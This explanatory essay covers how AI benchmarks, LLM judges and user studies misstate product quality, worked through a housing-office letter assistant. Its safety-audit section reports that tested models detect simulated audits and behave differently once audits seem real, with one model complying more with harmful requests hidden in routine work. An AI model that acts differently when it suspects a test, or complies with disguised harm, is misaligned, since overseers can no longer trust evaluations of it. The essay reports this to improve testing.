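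The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got *c* of its six answers to one question right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is:

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

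If five of six answers are right, this gives 5/15, or 33 percent, although the single-try score is 83 percent. The score for a family is the product of the four questions' results.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
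| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time. Both figures come from the same answers and marks, so the difference is due entirely to the definition of quality.

Each column suits a different use. A programmer who can test every answer and discard the bad ones needs to know whether the model can produce a correct answer within several tries. A tenant who asks once needs the single-try figure. An office that sends out the assistant's replies without reading them needs to know how consistent the model is. Even the single-try score should worry that office, because 97 percent accuracy means about 30 wrong replies in every 1,000 letters.

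Gemini 4 Neon's mistakes cluster on particular questions, most of which involve pictures. If the mistakes fell at random, its single-try score of 96.8 percent would imply 16 right answers in a row about 59 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 85.8 percent. Misreading images accounted for 73 percent of all the models' wrong answers. The nine most consistent models got whole families right 83 to 97 percent of the time on text-only questions and 64 to 89 percent of the time on questions with images. The letter assistant works from photographs, so the lower range is more relevant to it.

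Quality also depends on a model's settings. Developers let customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and less reasoning is cheaper. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent at the low setting. If a software company sells a product that runs at the low setting but quotes the 80.5 percent score, it overstates the consistency its customers will get.

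Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, which makes the test harder than ordinary work, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. Individual volunteers correctly answered 91 percent of the original questions, one from each family, but each volunteer tried a question only once.

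### When another model marks the answers

Ontario could ask medical professionals to check two notes from each AI scribe, but Kelly and colleagues had 58,752 answers to mark. Like many evaluators, they used a language model as the judge, which compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. They then used a different company's model to review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3 percent of them as possibly correct.

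That check is useful, but it covers only the answers that the judge rejected. The judge accepted about 52,900 others. If 1 percent of those were wrong, the models made roughly 530 errors in addition to the 5,552 that the judge caught.

Accepting bad answers is the more dangerous fault, because some products may benefit from it more than others. Let *t* be the share of a product's answers that are truly good, *a* the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *b* the share of bad answers that it passes:

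$$\text{reported score} = a\,t + b\,(1-t)$$

Suppose the judge passes 98 percent of good answers from two products. Product A writes plainly, and 80 percent of its answers are good. The judge passes 10 percent of its bad answers, so its reported score is 80.4 percent. Only 70 percent of product B's answers are good, but its bad answers are fluent and the judge passes half of them, so it gets a higher score of 83.6 percent.

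To find *a* and *b*, an auditor should have people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts mark a random sample of each product's answers, including ones the judge passed. A sample from only one product, or only of answers the judge failed, would miss the problem in this example.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, did part of this when they needed a judge to spot models that suspected they were being tested. They labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several judges' results with those labels. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the labels better than one that scored everything at once. But all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for this suspicion, so the comparison can't measure how many cases a judge would miss among unflagged transcripts.

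Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may miss the same flaws. Desai and colleagues found a possible sign of this in benchmarks that used a model as the judge. These benchmarks ranked the tested models similarly, and sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. Shared biases among the judges could explain this, but so could the free-form answers that all these benchmarks ask for.

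The reference answers need checking too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A model that answered every question correctly would have scored at most 84 percent on that set. The 99 were selected text-only questions that need multi-step reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam.

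### From the model's answer to a person's decision

Even a perfect judge grades only the model's answers, but the product's quality may also depend on what people do with them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference this makes in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

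The researchers assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
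| Participants using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, so part of the drop from 95 percent happened because the model didn't get all the information it needed. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. The rest of the drop happened because participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had mentioned it. The choice was hard because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants had no good way to tell which.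 In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while participants who used it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. Replacing the participants with models that played patients didn't solve the problem, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results only weakly matched the human ones.

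The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also only acting out an illness. So the percentages are a poor estimate of the risk from a medical chatbot today. The study's design, especially its control group, is still a good template for the housing office, which needs to know whether tenants do better with the assistant than without it.

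### What safety scores leave out

Developers also publish scores for *alignment*, meaning how well a model behaves as people intend. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 alignment benchmarks. Two trained coders read each benchmark's documentation and rated how fully it scored eight aspects of working with a user, such as asking for clarification and remembering what the user had said. None gave any credit for helping users check an answer, for example by pointing out assumptions or doubts. In the medical study, that help might have mattered more than a slightly higher knowledge score.

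The researchers then tried to supply what was missing. They tested three leading models in four setups, from a plain chatbot to one with explicit instructions to support checking, and collected 180 transcripts. The instructions raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. Each combination of model and setup had only about 15 transcripts, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. A company that switches its assistant to a new model should therefore retest its instructions.

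The audit does not cover every alignment benchmark, and those it covers may do well at measuring what they were designed to measure, such as truthfulness. But it is a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that a product is safe to rely on.

Some safety tests try to simulate real use. In Petri, a tool that AI companies use before releasing a model, an auditing model invents a scenario and plays the users and computer systems in it, while the tested model responds. The result is informative only if the tested model behaves as it would in real use, which it may not do if it recognises the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how realistic these audits seem by showing the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the audit half the time.

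| Tested model | Standard audits that won | After making the audits more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improvement came from drafting several versions of each step in the scenario and revising them in response to the tested model's criticism. The audits became more convincing but less focused on the behaviour they were meant to test.

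The tested models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits. Standard audits tended to make harmful requests openly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the realistic audits placed the harm inside routine work, it complied more often. The overall score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the models but fell for GPT-5.5, so an auditor can't assume that unrealistic tests always make a model look better. The detection figures probably overstate how often models realise they are in a test, because identifying a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted. Still, a company that reports a clean result from simulated audits should report how realistic they were.

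### Testing an evaluation contract on the letter assistant

Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation contract that a buyer and a vendor could use to tie a score to a stated claim. They want evaluators to start from the claim and then decide what data it needs, because a team that starts from its existing data will tend to stretch the claim to fit. They also want the parties to agree before launch, since nobody can later recover events that the product never recorded. Their proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tried it on a working system.

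Reynolds adds a rule for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim, leaves it unresolved, or defeats it. In a hypothetical law firm that tolerates errors in up to 3 percent of its finished memos, one bad memo in 200 supports the claim, because the true error rate is very probably below 2.4 percent. Two bad memos leave the claim unresolved, because the upper limit rises to 3.1 percent, and eighteen defeat it. The unresolved verdict stops a vendor from presenting a lack of evidence as a pass.

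A contract for the letter assistant could look like this.

| Part of the contract | What the housing office and the company agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 90 percent of tenants who use the assistant will know the right deadline afterwards |
| Outcome | The tenant writes down the date, and two housing lawyers have worked it out independently |
| Opportunities | Every tenant who starts to use the assistant, including those who give up |
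| Setting | Phone photographs of letters from landlords in this city, with a named model version and fixed settings |
| Data collection | A researcher who does not work for the company records the answers |
| Comparator | Tenants who read the same kinds of letter without the assistant |
| Verdict | Supported if the whole 95 percent interval is above 90 percent, defeated if it is all below, otherwise unresolved |

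Suppose the office recruits 600 tenants and gives the assistant to half of them, chosen at random. The assistant states the right date in 285 of 300 conversations, or 95 percent. Afterwards, 246 of those 300 tenants, or 82 percent, write down the right date, with an interval of about 77 to 86 percent, so the claim fails. The developer's 97 percent and the company's 95 percent can both be accurate, but a buyer who saw only those figures would have expected the product to pass.

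But only 210 of the 300 tenants without the assistant get the date right. So with the assistant, 12 more in every 100 tenants get it right, with an interval of about 5 to 19. The office could reasonably adopt the assistant under a more modest claim, or ask the company to make it end each conversation with the date in large type and then repeat the test. Without the comparison group, the contract would have led the office to reject a product that helps people.

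The contract also depends on who drafts it. If the company had defined the outcome as "the assistant states the right date", the same test would have supported the claim. Independence is also difficult because the company usually has the best records of how people use its product. The office can let the company supply the conversation logs as long as somebody else collects the tenants' answers.

Repeating a trial with 600 tenants every time the developer updates the model would be expensive. Reynolds suggests repeating only the parts that a change affects. The office could keep the letters and the lawyers' answers, run the new version on them in an afternoon, and bring tenants back if the replies had changed noticeably.

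### The case for broad benchmarks

Defenders of general benchmarks can point out that hardly any buyer will run a trial on 18 models. A housing office needs an easier way to narrow the field, and good evidence suggests that broad scores provide one. Desai and colleagues' result casts doubt on whether ability benchmarks measure what their names suggest, but it also supports using them for this purpose. If reasoning and knowledge tests rank models in much the same order, a model that does well on one will probably do well on the other. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models and 12 tests that found a strong general factor behind the scores.

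*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses many benchmark results and each model's size to estimate a few underlying abilities. These estimates predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation more accurately than an existing method did.

Humanity's First Exam offers further support, because the definition of success changes its scores dramatically but barely changes the order of the models. The 18 models rank the same by single tries as by 16 right answers in a row, except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. A buyer choosing between models could have used either measure, but the definition matters when the buyer asks whether the best model is good enough.

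Defenders could even cite part of the medical study in their favor. The models identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, so the tests had measured real medical knowledge, and a better-designed product might have conveyed more of it to users.

Most of this evidence shows that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others, which is a weaker claim than saying they predict usefulness at work. Even that relationship may not last. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single factor explained 92 percent of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after the arrival of models that reason before answering.

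The case is even weaker for safety. In another study that Reynolds cites, researchers gave language models questionnaires designed to measure human attitudes, then watched how the models behaved in matching tasks. The models that scored as more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show less of that bias in the tasks. The housing office could sensibly use ability scores to cut a list of 18 models to three, but using a bias score the same way might eliminate the model that would treat its tenants best.
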